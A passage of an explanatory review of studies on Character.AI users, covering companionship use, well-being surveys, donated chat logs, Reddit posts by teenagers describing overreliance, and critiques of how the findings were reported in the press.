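# Studies of Character.AI users: companionship and well-being

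## Character.AI and how its users are studied

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with invented or borrowed characters. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes the characters' replies. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and opened a test version to the public in September 2022. Some people use the characters for games, stories or homework. Others treat a character as a friend, confidant or lover. This is called companionship use, which means using a chatbot as a personal, human-like partner rather than for entertainment, for productivity or out of curiosity. Researchers have done a small number of studies on whether these users are better or worse off.

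### The platform

Character.AI's users create its characters by filling in a form, which Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. The form requires a name and a greeting, which is the message that usually opens a chat. Optional fields hold a tagline (to help other people find the character), a description and a definition. The platform feeds all this text to its language model, which generates the character's replies. New characters are public unless the creator changes the setting, so other people can chat with them. Some characters imitate real people such as Elon Musk, some come from fiction (such as Dumbledore) and some are original. Kieserman and colleagues put the platform's size at more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters.

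Replika, an older companion app, gives each user a single bot to customise, so it is fairly clear what a user means by "my relationship with my chatbot". But a Character.AI user may play a fantasy adventure with one character, practise Spanish with another and confide in a third, and a survey answer about "character chatbots" has to cover all of them.

Replika officially admits only adults, whereas Character.AI used to accept users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*). On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, Character.AI announced that it would ban teenagers from chatting with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). From 25 November,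 users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended chats with characters. They kept access to other features, such as making videos and stories, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that about two million people, or 10% of 20 million users, would lose access to chat.

Character.AI is now bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). The research therefore describes the platform as it was between late 2022 and the spring of 2026.

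### Four sources of evidence

Character.AI's own records would show who chats, for how long, with which characters, and what changed when the company altered its software, but the outside researchers whose studies appear here had no access to them. Five researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon ran the main survey. They first released it as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026. A year later, the same five and two new colleagues went back to users for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In both papers, the researchers acknowledge that they could not see the platform's moderation rules or design changes, so they could not know whether an update had made the characters warmer or more guarded halfway through. Outside researchers have had to use four substitutes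 for the company's records.

**Paid surveys.** Surveys let researchers ask users how they feel, which chat text doesn't reliably show. Both surveys recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They admitted only adult native English speakers in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had chatted with at least three characters. They therefore exclude teenagers, people outside the United States, newcomers, people who talk to only one character, and the many users who don't take paid surveys.

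**Donated chat logs.** Researchers can compare what users typed in their chats with what the same users reported in the survey. For the first survey, Zhang and colleagues built a Chrome extension that let participants export their conversations, remove sensitive passages and upload the file for a $20 bonus. The donated logs exclude people who found the procedure too fiddly or their chats too private, and donors chose which conversations to share.

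**Public Reddit posts** are the only one of the four sources that reaches users who identify themselves as minors. People post under pseudonyms and may admit things that they would not tell a parent or an interviewer. Namvarpour and colleagues searched the main Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "unhealthy". They then used a language model to pick out posts whose writers stated or clearly implied an age of 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. Posts found this way can show in detail what a struggle with the platform is like, but not how common such struggles are. The search terms select for posts about problems, and contented users have little reason to post about dependence.

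**Scraped character descriptions.** Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues scraped Character.AI, using a program to copy its web pages in bulk. They started from a list of characters published by the platform, went to the pages of those characters' creators, and copied the other public characters they found. They collected 5,761,412 descriptions by 337,863 creators. The descriptions are good evidence of what creators want a character to be, but they contain no conversations, and the collection misses private characters and users who chat without creating anything.

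### What the surveys measure

The survey research relies mainly on four scales, which the researchers adapted from older questionnaires. For most items, participants rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Measure | Contents | Sample item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being score | Six statements on life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging | "I am satisfied with my life." | Average, from 1 to 7 |
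| Interaction intensity | Seven items on time, number of chatbots, routine and feelings about use | "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots." | Average, after putting the items on a common scale |
| Self-disclosure | Seven statements in the first survey, three in the follow-up | "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot." | Average, from 1 to 7 |
| Close network size | Two questions, one on relatives and one on friends | How many friends the participant can talk to about private matters | Sum, from 2 to 12 |

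The well-being score reverses the two negative statements, so strong agreement with "I feel lonely" lowers the score. Three of its six items (loneliness, support, belonging) concern other people. Someone with few confidants will therefore tend to score lower partly because of what the items measure, whatever effect chatbots have.

Interaction intensity is measured with seven items, only one of which is about time spent per day. Another is about how many chatbots the participant feels able to discuss private matters with. The other five are statements about habit and attitude: that chatting is an everyday activity, that it belongs to the daily routine, and that the user is proud of it, feels out of touch without it, and would be sorry to lose it. Two people who chat for an hour a day can therefore get quite different scores if one is proud of the habit and the other is ashamed. Zhang and colleagues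 checked whether behaviour and attitude should be separate scales. The two parts correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the main results were the same either way, so they kept a single score. That choice is reasonable, but it makes a finding such as "more intense users feel better" hard to interpret, because pride in a habit may itself be a sign of feeling good.

Self-disclosure means telling a chatbot personal thoughts, feelings or experiences. The scale measures how willing users say they are to do this, not how much they have told it. Many of the items also make an unstated comparison. "Easier" presumably means easier than with a person, so a very shy participant could score high while confiding little in people or chatbots.

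The first survey measures social isolation by close network size, which is scored from two questions. Each question has six answers, from "none" to "more than nine people", and a participant who answers "none" to both gets a 2, so the score is not a count of people. For the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues added a question about how much time per day participants spend with other people in person. The two measures may differ, since a person can spend all day with colleagues and confide in nobody.

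### Two rival predictions

Both main hypotheses come from earlier research on the internet and social media. Researchers have long debated whether going online helps or harms lonely people. In 1998, Robert Kraut, a co-author of both surveys, was already writing about the internet's effect on social involvement.

According to the social compensation hypothesis, people with few human ties turn to chatbots to make up for the lack, and benefit from doing so. A chatbot is always available, costs little and does not judge. If the hypothesis is right, users with small close networks should be more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and the gap in well-being between isolated and well-connected people should be narrower among companionship users than among everyone else.

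According to the social displacement hypothesis, people who use chatbots heavily should see less of other people and feel worse as a result. Time and attention given to a chatbot are not available for friends and family, and a chatbot may not replace everything human contact does for well-being. In the first survey, Zhang and colleagues tested a closely related idea they call social substitution, in which heavy chatbot use may reduce the benefit people get from their existing relationships, even if the number of relationships stays the same.

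A survey taken at one point in time could find that isolated people use chatbots for companionship more often than others do, but this would fit both the compensation and displacement hypotheses. They may have been isolated first and gone looking for company, as the compensation hypothesis holds, or they may have become isolated because of the chatbot, as the displacement hypothesis holds. To distinguish the two, researchers need to know whether isolated users benefit from the chatbot and whether the isolation or the chatbot use came first. Both hypotheses could also be true, of different people.

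### Reading the statistics

One invented survey of 1,000 chat app users can illustrate the statistical terms. Some use the app mainly for companionship and the rest do not, and the researcher wants to know how the two groups differ in well-being.

A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. Here it predicts the well-being score from companionship use, age, gender and other factors. Each predictor has a coefficient, written as β in the surveys. If the coefficient for companionship use is −0.4, companionship users score on average 0.4 points lower than other users of the same age and gender. The chatbot may not have caused this difference, because unhappier people may have been more likely to seek it out.

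A survey of another 1,000 users would have given a slightly different number. The 95% confidence interval gives that uncertainty as a range, say from −0.6 to −0.2. If the researcher repeated the survey many times and calculated a range each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. An interval from −0.9 to 0.1 would include zero, so the researcher could not rule out that there is no difference, but this would not show that there is none.

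Now suppose the gap depends on how intensely people use the app. An interaction term is the part of the regression that tests for this. (The word has nothing to do with interacting with a chatbot.) Count intensity in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with zero for the average user, and let the interaction term be −0.2:

gap in well-being = −0.4 − 0.2 × intensity

The gap is −0.4 for a user of average intensity, −0.6 for one a standard deviation above average, and −0.2 for one a standard deviation below. Testing the compensation hypothesis requires a similar interaction term, with close network size in place of intensity. The hypothesis predicts that companionship use will look better among users with smaller close networks.

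Finally, if 200 of the 1,000 users donate their chat logs, and lonely people are more willing to donate than others, anyone who analysed only the logs would mistake the habits of lonely donors for those of users in general. Selection correction, which the economist James Heckman devised, is a two-step method for correcting this. The first equation estimates how likely each of the 1,000 users was to donate, based on facts known about all of them. The second analyses the 200 donors and includes an extra term calculated from those estimates. A user who donated despite an estimated 5% chance of doing so probably had some unrecorded reason. If such reasons are correlated with low well-being, the extra term is meant to absorb their effect so that it doesn't distort the coefficient for companionship use.

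The method rests on assumptions about people's unrecorded reasons, and it is more reliable when the first equation includes a variable that affects participation but not well-being. The same problem arises when only some participants return for a second survey, but for their follow-up Zhang and colleagues had a plausible variable of this kind: the number of Prolific tasks a participant had already completed to a client's satisfaction. This should predict who answers a second invitation better than it predicts who is happy. Their correction for donated logs in the first survey has no such variable. It predicts donation from age, gender, relationship status and length of use, all of which also appear in the equation for well-being, so it depends much more on the assumptions.

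## What the survey of 1,131 users found

The survey first appeared in June 2025, under a different title from the journal article. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,836 people enrolled through Prolific, and 1,417 met the entry conditions on language, country and experience with Character.AI. Of these, 1,131 finished the questionnaire, which took about ten minutes and paid $4. Each participant answered once, so the researchers could compare users with one another but could not track how individuals changed over time.

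### Who counts as a companionship user

The survey asked about companionship use in two ways, with very different results. In a multiple-choice question about their primary use, 11.8% of participants (about 133 people) chose companionship over productivity, entertainment, curiosity and "other". In an open question, participants described their relationship with character chatbots in a few keywords. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify these descriptions, and it classified 51.0% of participants (about 577 people) as describing some kind of companion. Three people checked a sample of 50 descriptions and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications for 92% of them on average.

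The multiple-choice question misses a lot of companionship use. Someone who plays fantasy games most evenings and confides in a character once a week would answer "entertainment". The open question probably overcounts companionship use. Its wording, which Zhang and colleagues print in their supplement, suggests four possible answers: "friend, system, partner, tool". Two of those sound like companionship, and a paid participant in a hurry could copy one. A person who wrote "friend and tool" counted as both a companionship user and a productivity user.

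The multiple-choice option is also broader than it looks. It covers both seeing chatbots as a personal, human-like means of interaction and using them "to strengthen social interactions with other people". A shy person who practices small talk with a character before a party could choose the same option as someone who has stopped socializing.

Among participants who did not choose companionship as their main use, 46.8% still described a companion. This implies that about 110 of the 133 who did choose it also described one. The multiple-choice measure therefore identifies a small group whose main use is companionship, and the description measure adds more than 460 people for whom it is one use among several.

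### The gap in well-being

Well-being scores were lower among people who chose companionship as their main use (coefficient −0.48) and among people who described a companion (−0.32). These figures take account of interaction intensity, age, gender, relationship status and length of use. More intense users tended to have higher well-being scores (+0.27).

All three results have a p-value below .001, so if the true value were zero, fewer than one survey in 1,000 would produce a coefficient this far from zero. These p-values also mean that the 95% confidence intervals must lie within −0.77 to −0.19 for main use, −0.51 to −0.13 for description, and 0.11 to 0.43 for intensity.

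The regressions start from a baseline of about 4.6, so the coefficients are in points on the 1-to-7 well-being scale, and −0.48 is about half a point. The item statistics in the supplement imply that the score has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which would make the gap roughly a third of a standard deviation, though the paper does not report this figure itself. The gap between single users and users in a relationship was similar, with single users scoring 0.47 points lower. The average participant scored about 4.8, so someone half a point lower would still be above the scale's midpoint of 4.

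The half-point gap is between users of equal intensity. In regressions that leave intensity out, main-use companionship users score only 0.28 points lower when the formula includes self-disclosure, and 0.22 points lower when it includes close network size. The gap probably shrinks because companionship users also score higher on intensity, which goes with higher well-being and so offsets part of the difference. Whether to control for intensity is debatable, because it includes pride in using chatbots. The −0.48 therefore compares a companionship user with, say, a role-player who is just as proud of the hobby. The overall difference in well-being between companionship users and other users is probably smaller than half a point.

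### Heavier use and more disclosure

Zhang and colleagues then added interaction terms to test whether the gap depends on how people use the chatbots. The table shows the results for both measures of companionship use.

| | Companionship as main use | Companionship in description |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in well-being | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| Change in gap per unit of intensity | −0.31 | 0.01 (interval includes zero) |
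| Change in gap per unit of self-disclosure | −0.38 | −0.11 (interval includes zero) |
| Change in gap per unit of close network size | 0.07 (interval includes zero) | 0.01 (interval includes zero) |

Among people who mainly used chatbots for something other than companionship, well-being was 0.30 points higher for each unit of intensity. Among those who mainly used them for companionship, the slope was 0.30 − 0.31, or about zero, so heavy and light users had about the same well-being. The gap between the two groups widens with intensity only because well-being is higher among the more intense users in the first group. The regression doesn't show that heavy use of AI companions correlates with lower well-being, as the subtitle of the newsletter article *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* says.

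Among users who mainly used chatbots for companionship, well-being was lower the more willing they were to confide in chatbots, with a slope of −0.30 per unit (0.08 − 0.38). For other users, willingness to confide made almost no difference (+0.08). The researchers suggest that people who open up to a chatbot may make themselves vulnerable without getting the care a human friend would give, or that people who already feel bad may both seek companionship and have more to confide. The scale gives some support to the second explanation, since shy people can score high on it without having confided much.

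The evidence for both interactions is not very strong. Both rest on about 130 people, of whom only a few dozen can be far above or below average in intensity or disclosure, and the interaction for intensity only just passes the usual threshold (p below .05). Neither appears with the description measure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a limited sample or the different classification could explain why the disclosure result disappears. A limited sample is a poor explanation, since the description measure splits the participants almost in half, which should make an interaction easier to detect. The different classification is more plausible, because people who come to Character.AI mainly for company may differ from people who happen to call a character a friend.

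### Are isolated users worse off?

People with smaller close networks were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship (a coefficient of −0.03), and they had much lower well-being. Well-being was about half a point lower for each standard deviation decrease in network size, or about two points on its 2-to-12 scale. Isolated companionship users therefore tend to score low for two separate reasons, but this doesn't show whether companionship use is better or worse for isolated people than for others.

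The social compensation hypothesis predicts a negative interaction between companionship use and network size, whereas the interaction should be positive if isolated people are especially vulnerable. The estimate was 0.07 (p = .51), with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.28. Taken at face value, it implies a gap of about −0.29 for someone one standard deviation below average in network size and −0.15 for someone one above. Across the interval, the gap for the more isolated person ranges from −0.08 to −0.50. The estimate from the description measure, based on far more companionship users, was 0.01.

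The last version of the paper adds two tests designed to support a finding of no effect. The first, a Bayes factor, compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Its value of 6.55 means the data are about six and a half times as probable if there is no interaction as they are under the alternative the researchers chose, which is moderate evidence for no interaction. The second, an equivalence test, checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, here within ±0.10. The interval from −0.14 to 0.28 extends beyond those limits, so the test presumably uses a different scale from the coefficient, and the Bayes factor is easier to rely on.

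The survey found no evidence that using Character.AI for companionship makes up for a lack of friends, and no good evidence that it harms people without friends more than others.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on a different interaction, between network size and interaction intensity, which was −0.11 (p below .001). They read it as support for social substitution. The coefficient does fit that hypothesis, but an interaction term can be read from either side. Here are the well-being scores that the regression predicts for users one unit above or below average on each variable. (The levels shift with age, gender and relationship status, but the differences between cells stay the same.)

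| | Low intensity | High intensity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small close network | 3.71 | 4.41 | 0.70 |
| Large close network | 4.95 | 5.21 | 0.26 |
| Difference | 1.24 | 0.80 | |

The researchers' interpretation comes from the table's columns, where a large network goes with 1.24 points more well-being among light users but only 0.80 among heavy users. In the rows, heavy use goes with 0.70 points more well-being among people with few confidants but only 0.26 among people with many. A supporter of social compensation could cite the same coefficient as evidence that isolated people benefit most from chatbots. That evidence would also be weak, because intensity includes attitudes such as pride and this regression doesn't distinguish companionship from other uses. Nothing in the data favors either reading.

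### From the preprint to the headlines

Zhang and colleagues at first made a stronger claim about isolated users. In the abstract of their first preprint, they wrote that companionship use was associated with lower well-being, particularly when people "lack strong human social support", and in the introduction they said the link was strongest for users with limited support in real life. But in the results section they called the interaction between companionship use and network size negligible.

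The researchers toned this down in revision. They had first described users without strong human support as apparently more susceptible to the risks. In a revised discussion, they say only that they found no evidence of companionship use offsetting the lower well-being that goes with having few close ties. The regressions support that narrower claim. They also replaced the preprint's subtitle, *How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*, with a title that joins the two subjects with "and" instead of saying that one influences the other. The results hardly changed. The coefficient for main use, for example, went from −0.47 to −0.48. The revised discussion still includes the warning that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human networks, which depends on reading the table above by its columns.

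In August 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI returned to the stronger version of the claim in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The article's opening summary says that users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. They do score lower than the average user, because having few confidants and using AI for companionship are both associated with lower scores. But the article also says that intense use among people with small networks correlated with poor well-being, most strongly when companionship was the main motive. In the regression behind the table, isolated heavy users score higher than isolated light users. None of the regressions that the researchers tabulate combines intensity, network size and companionship use, which would be needed to support the claim about companionship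 as the main motive.

The university's news site reprinted the article with a summary that makes an even stronger claim. According to Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, people with limited offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey measured loneliness only once, so it can't show whether users became lonelier.

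Other outlets repeated the claim. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) said chatbots might reinforce loneliness in people with limited social networks in particular. El Español published a similar message in *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026), whose title means that AI chatbots promising to fight loneliness may end up making it worse. PhillyVoice wrote of a cycle of loneliness. Such a cycle may exist, as the researchers themselves suggest, but a survey taken at one point in time can't detect it.

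### Other explanations for the gap

The survey relies almost entirely on self-reports, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may misremember, misread a question or give answers that make them look good. They respond mainly by noting that companionship use is also linked to lower well-being in the donated chat logs, which don't depend on memory.

The open answers in the supplement also raise doubts about whether every participant was describing their own use of Character.AI. The researchers asked how chatbots had affected participants' lives for better and for worse. Many answers are personal and specific. One participant wrote "I do not talk to my husband anymore", while another said chatbots had helped with depression and loneliness. But others describe help with résumés, homework or looking things up, which sounds more like ChatGPT than Character.AI. A few read like text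 pasted from a chatbot, such as an answer that begins "Enhance Productivity: Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants". If some participants were answering about other products, or not really answering, the survey's estimates are less precise and possibly biased.

A confounding factor may make people both unhappy and interested in AI companionship. The regressions adjust for age, gender, relationship status and length of use, and some also adjust for network size. The control variables listed in the supplement do not include personality, mental illness, income or recent losses such as bereavement.

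Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, was the strongest predictor of loneliness in a smaller survey by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), with a standardised coefficient of 0.36. Their paper, *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, was presented at a conference on AI ethics. They surveyed 404 adults who used companion chatbots at least weekly. About 30% (some 123 people) used Character.AI, and the rest used products such as Replika and Snapchat's My AI. Only 12% had started for companionship, close to the 11.8% who gave it as their main use in the larger survey. Neurotic people are probably also more drawn to companionship use. If so, personality explains part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found.

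Liu and colleagues also found that people with longer chatbot sessions were very slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but the link was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for personality, network size and "problematic use", which is use that people struggle to control. Long sessions may still contribute to loneliness by leading to problematic use, and adjusting for problematic use would hide that effect. The researchers also sorted users into seven types, including one with heavy use and below-average loneliness (18% of the sample) and one with moderate use and high loneliness (14%). The types overlap so much that they are better treated as illustrations than as distinct kinds of people.

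Reverse causation is possible, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots for company. The size of the well-being gap doesn't show which came first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a separate study that followed people over time and found tentative signs of influence in both directions. The researchers called their analyses exploratory, and in one, heavier chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection later.

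Zhang and colleagues accept that their survey can't establish cause. They call for research that follows users over time, which they later did, and for experiments that randomly assign people to use chatbots for companionship or for something else. The closest experiment by members of the group studied ChatGPT users instead. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day, though most had been using them for productivity.

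## What donated chats, Reddit posts and characters show

The survey relied on users' own accounts of how they used chatbots. To see what people actually typed, Zhang and colleagues also analysed chat logs that 237 of the 1,131 participants donated. The logs hold 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about 20 sessions per donor and 100 messages per session. (The first preprint had 244 donors, a number that Stanford (2026) still gave in its news coverage of the published article.)

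### From chat log to companionship score

Donors exported their chats with the browser extension described earlier, which kept the file on their own computer until they uploaded it. The researchers split the logs into sessions, each starting with a character's greeting.

Llama 3-70B, a Meta model that the researchers ran on their own server, then summarized the user's purpose in each session in at most two sentences, without names. GPT-4o received only these summaries, so the raw chats never went to OpenAI. It assigned each summary to one category: companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. A donor's companionship score is the share of their sessions classified as companionship.

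Three people checked samples of the output and agreed, on average, with 97% of the summaries and 93% of the classifications. They were judging answers the models had already given, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the sessions themselves. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the definition of companionship much as a person would, but not that the definition suits Character.AI. The instructions for GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues print in their supplement, contain no rule for role-play. One donated session is a romance between a prince and a goblin girl who have swapped bodies. GPT-4o had to classify sessions like this as companionship or entertainment from a two-sentence summary.

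### What the donors talked about

GPT-4o also sorted the sessions by theme, and the same donor could appear under several themes.

| Theme | Published share | Equivalent number of donors, out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional and social support | 80.33% | 196 |
| Storytelling and playing characters | 77.87% | 190 |
| Romantic and intimate role-play | 68.03% | 166 |
| Risky and dark role-play | 30.74% | 75 |
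| Debate and analysis | 24.59% | 60 |
| Philosophical and moral questions | 22.95% | 56 |

Zhang and colleagues present the percentages as shares of sessions, but they are almost certainly shares of people. All six match a whole number of donors out of the preprint's 244, to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had counted sessions. The first row therefore probably means that 80% of donors looked for support in at least one conversation, and some of them may have done so in only one session out of twenty. The theme is also broad, since it includes talking about one's day and asking for health advice.

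In a separate analysis, Llama 3-70B rated a message as high in self-disclosure if the user revealed personal details or something sensitive or painful. Among conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 41.4% a wish for romantic connection, 31.5% current difficulties in life, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Low-disclosure conversations were more often about philosophical views (26.2%) or things the user found hard to learn (12.9%). The 18.0% figure covers only high-disclosure conversations, so it is not the share of all chats that involved suicidal thoughts.

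Two other figures in the preprint contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues write that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship session, as did 47.8% of donors whose main use was something else. For both to be true, about 86% of donors would need to have chosen companionship as their main use, compared with 11.8% in the whole survey. The revised preprint of May 2026 still contains both numbers. The 92.9% may describe only the donors whose main use was companionship, since there should have been about 28 of them and 26 out of 28 is 92.9%. In that case, a little over half of all donors had a companionship session.

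### Companionship chats and well-being

Donors with a higher companionship score had lower well-being (coefficient −0.27, p below .01). With that p-value, the 95% confidence interval must lie between about −0.48 and −0.06. The coefficient is probably for a one-standard-deviation increase in the score, because a sample of 237 people would be unlikely to give so precise an estimate of the difference between donors with no companionship sessions and donors with only companionship sessions.

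This result makes it less likely that the gap in the survey comes only from how unhappy people describe their chatbots. But the test isn't fully independent, because the donors had all taken the survey and their well-being scores come from the same six questions.

Interaction intensity was associated with higher well-being in the survey but showed no clear association among donors (−0.08). This may be because donors differed from the other participants. They were more often single, had used Character.AI for longer and were more willing to confide in chatbots, and they had lower well-being and lower interaction intensity. Zhang and colleagues write in the text of the supplement that donors had higher intensity, but the coefficient in their table is −0.57, and the caption matches the table.

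The selection correction is weak because every variable it uses to predict donation also appears in the equation for well-being. It also omits intensity and willingness to confide, although both strongly predicted who donated. When the researchers tried to test whether disclosure changed the link between companionship chats and well-being, the corrected model failed to converge, meaning the software could not reach a solution.

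Even a good correction would adjust only for who donated, not for which conversations they chose to share. If happy and unhappy people chatted in the same way, but unhappy people were more willing to share their intimate chats, the donated chats would show a false link between companionship and low well-being.

### Role-play or companionship?

Kieserman and colleagues conclude that people use Character.AI mainly for intimate role-play and storytelling, and they question whether most users want companionship. They scraped 5.76 million characters and analysed 2,468 that had English descriptions, of which 1,468 were among the most popular and 1,000 were chosen at random. They also read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums.

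Some 63% of the popular characters and 51% of the random ones are set up for an intimate relationship with the user. The popular sample better reflects what people use, because its typical character had exchanged nearly 29 million messages, compared with about 800 for a typical random one. Among popular characters, 26% involve a power imbalance (a boss and an assistant, for example), 22% involve violence or abuse, and 18% have a jealous or obsessive attachment. One character, "Mafia Boss Fling", had almost 134 million messages. Of the popular characters, 39% come from a named game, series or other fandom.

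A violent mafia boss is an odd choice of confidant, so the descriptions do suggest that many users want a story. But they show only how a chat is meant to begin, and people can get company out of a story. Kieserman and colleagues define intimate role-play as simulating a romantic, sexual or emotional connection, which overlaps heavily with companionship. One Reddit user in their study valued the experience of "being loved or taken care of by a significant other", which they had never had offline. (Researchers usually reword Reddit quotations to protect the people who posted them, as they did here.)

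A larger Reddit study seems to point the other way. For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the motives in 22,374 posts from the main Character.AI forum. The most common was "social fulfilment", meaning romance, friendship or family ties that users may lack in real life (2,997 posts). Next came managing emotions (2,387), fan fiction (1,701), other creative work (1,696) and violent play (1,254). These counts may be too high, because in a test on 400 posts the model labelled 134 mentions of a motive, while the researchers labelled 86.

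The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For example, Ma and colleagues illustrate social fulfilment with one post from someone who wanted to talk to their pirate husband, two vampire husbands and Viking husband. Kieserman and colleagues would presumably call that intimate role-play.

The overlap matters for the chat logs because a line that someone writes in character may or may not be self-disclosure. If a user tells a mafia husband "I have nobody but you", it could be a confession or just part of the plot. Ma and colleagues quote a lesbian user who sometimes plays romances with male characters "because I'm not my character and it's fun". But a user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues used fiction to act out situations from their own life that had triggered mental health episodes, and considered this an important part of recovery.

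Zhang and colleagues anticipated the problem for self-disclosure. They told Llama 3-70B to ignore statements about a fictional character's experiences but to count real feelings that users share during role-play. The rule is sensible, but the model often can't apply it without information about the user's life. The companionship score has no such rule, and some summaries in the supplement seem to report fiction as fact. In one, listed under emotional support, the user asks "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict. In another, the user discusses making and selling high-purity meth, supposedly from experience, which sounds a lot like the television series *Breaking Bad*.

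If the models misclassify fiction as companionship at random, the errors weaken the measured link with well-being, and the true association could be stronger than −0.27. But if unhappy people are especially fond of romantic role-play, part of the −0.27 may reflect their taste in fiction. The researchers could have checked for either problem by asking donors to label a few of their own sessions.

For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 adults who used companion apps, 15 of whom had used Character.AI. Interviewees described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, as well as over-reliance, stigma and withdrawal from other people. Rehearsal is role-play with a purpose outside the story, so it doesn't fit well under "companionship" or "entertainment". All 15 had also used at least one other companion app, so their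 experiences can't be attributed to Character.AI alone. The study also analyzed Reddit posts and found more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after people started using a chatbot, but that analysis covered only Replika users.

### Teenagers who worry about their use

The surveys excluded minors, so evidence about them has to come from other sources. Namvarpour and colleagues started with 5,535 Reddit posts containing words related to addiction and kept the 318 whose writers appeared to be 13 to 17 years old. These 318 posts came from 291 accounts, most of which contributed only one.

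These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of overuse. Dividing 318 by 5,535 gives the share of worried posts whose writers revealed they were teenagers. Dividing 291 accounts by the roughly two million minors who may have used the platform gives about 0.015%, but most people who struggle with an app never post about it.

The search terms also limit what the posts can show about why teenagers started using chatbots. Namvarpour and colleagues counted 39 posts about coping with stress or distress, 24 about loneliness and 13 about mental health support, but only 10 about creativity and 8 about boredom. They infer that teenagers who came to over-rely on chatbots were more likely to have started for emotional reasons than for fun. This may be true, but teenagers who use chatbots for fun without overusing them have no reason to write a post containing "unhealthy" or "addict". The researchers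 recorded no reason for starting in at least 224 of the 318 posts.

The researchers described the problems using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component model of behavioural addiction. A post could count towards more than one component.

| Component | Meaning | Examples, with number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with other goals or people | Frustration at own use (60), putting the app before everything else (40), shame (18) |
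| Salience | The activity dominates thoughts and feelings | Attachment to characters (43), obsessive use (30), lost relationships (24) |
| Withdrawal | Distress when use stops | Upset about updates (22), thinking about characters after quitting (5) |
| Tolerance | Use grows over time | Casual use that became serious (13), increasing use (5) |
| Relapse | Returning after trying to quit | Returning after a break (15) |
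| Mood modification | Use to feel better | Improved mood (13) |

The researchers searched the posts for these six components, so finding examples of each doesn't show that addiction is the right description. They acknowledge that the model may oversimplify what teenagers feel. Most of the posts under withdrawal are complaints about updates, which may not be a sign of addiction, since people complain when any product they like gets worse. But others are hard to explain that way, such as one by a teenager who could not sleep for fear that a chatbot "lover" would be gone by morning.

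Teenagers wrote about more concrete harms, including losing sleep, skipping meals and classes, getting worse grades and giving up hobbies such as drawing. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. Another had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues found similar complaints in 830 posts about "addiction" by users of unknown age. One of these users had spent almost seven hours a day on the platform to cure their loneliness and ended up lonelier. Another was grateful that it had drawn them away from more harmful addictions.

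The most common reason for cutting down or wanting to quit was realising that the app was doing harm (40 posts). In 36 posts, teenagers asked other users how to stop. Some lost interest when they made friends or started a relationship (18 posts). One teenager who had found a boyfriend no longer saw any point in role-playing with a bot. Others left because new content filters had made the characters dull (17 posts).

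Stories like that one fit the social compensation hypothesis, in which a chatbot fills a gap in someone's life, while the account of the neglected friend fits social displacement. Some accounts could fit both, if the teenagers started using the app because they were lonely and then withdrew further. Unlike the survey, the posts often include the order of events, but the writers were recalling those events after they had decided the app was a problem.

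## Following users for a year, and the question of cause

Surveying the same people twice records their first answers before any later changes happen. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 439 answered a second survey about 12 months after their first, and 108 of the 439 had stopped chatting by then.

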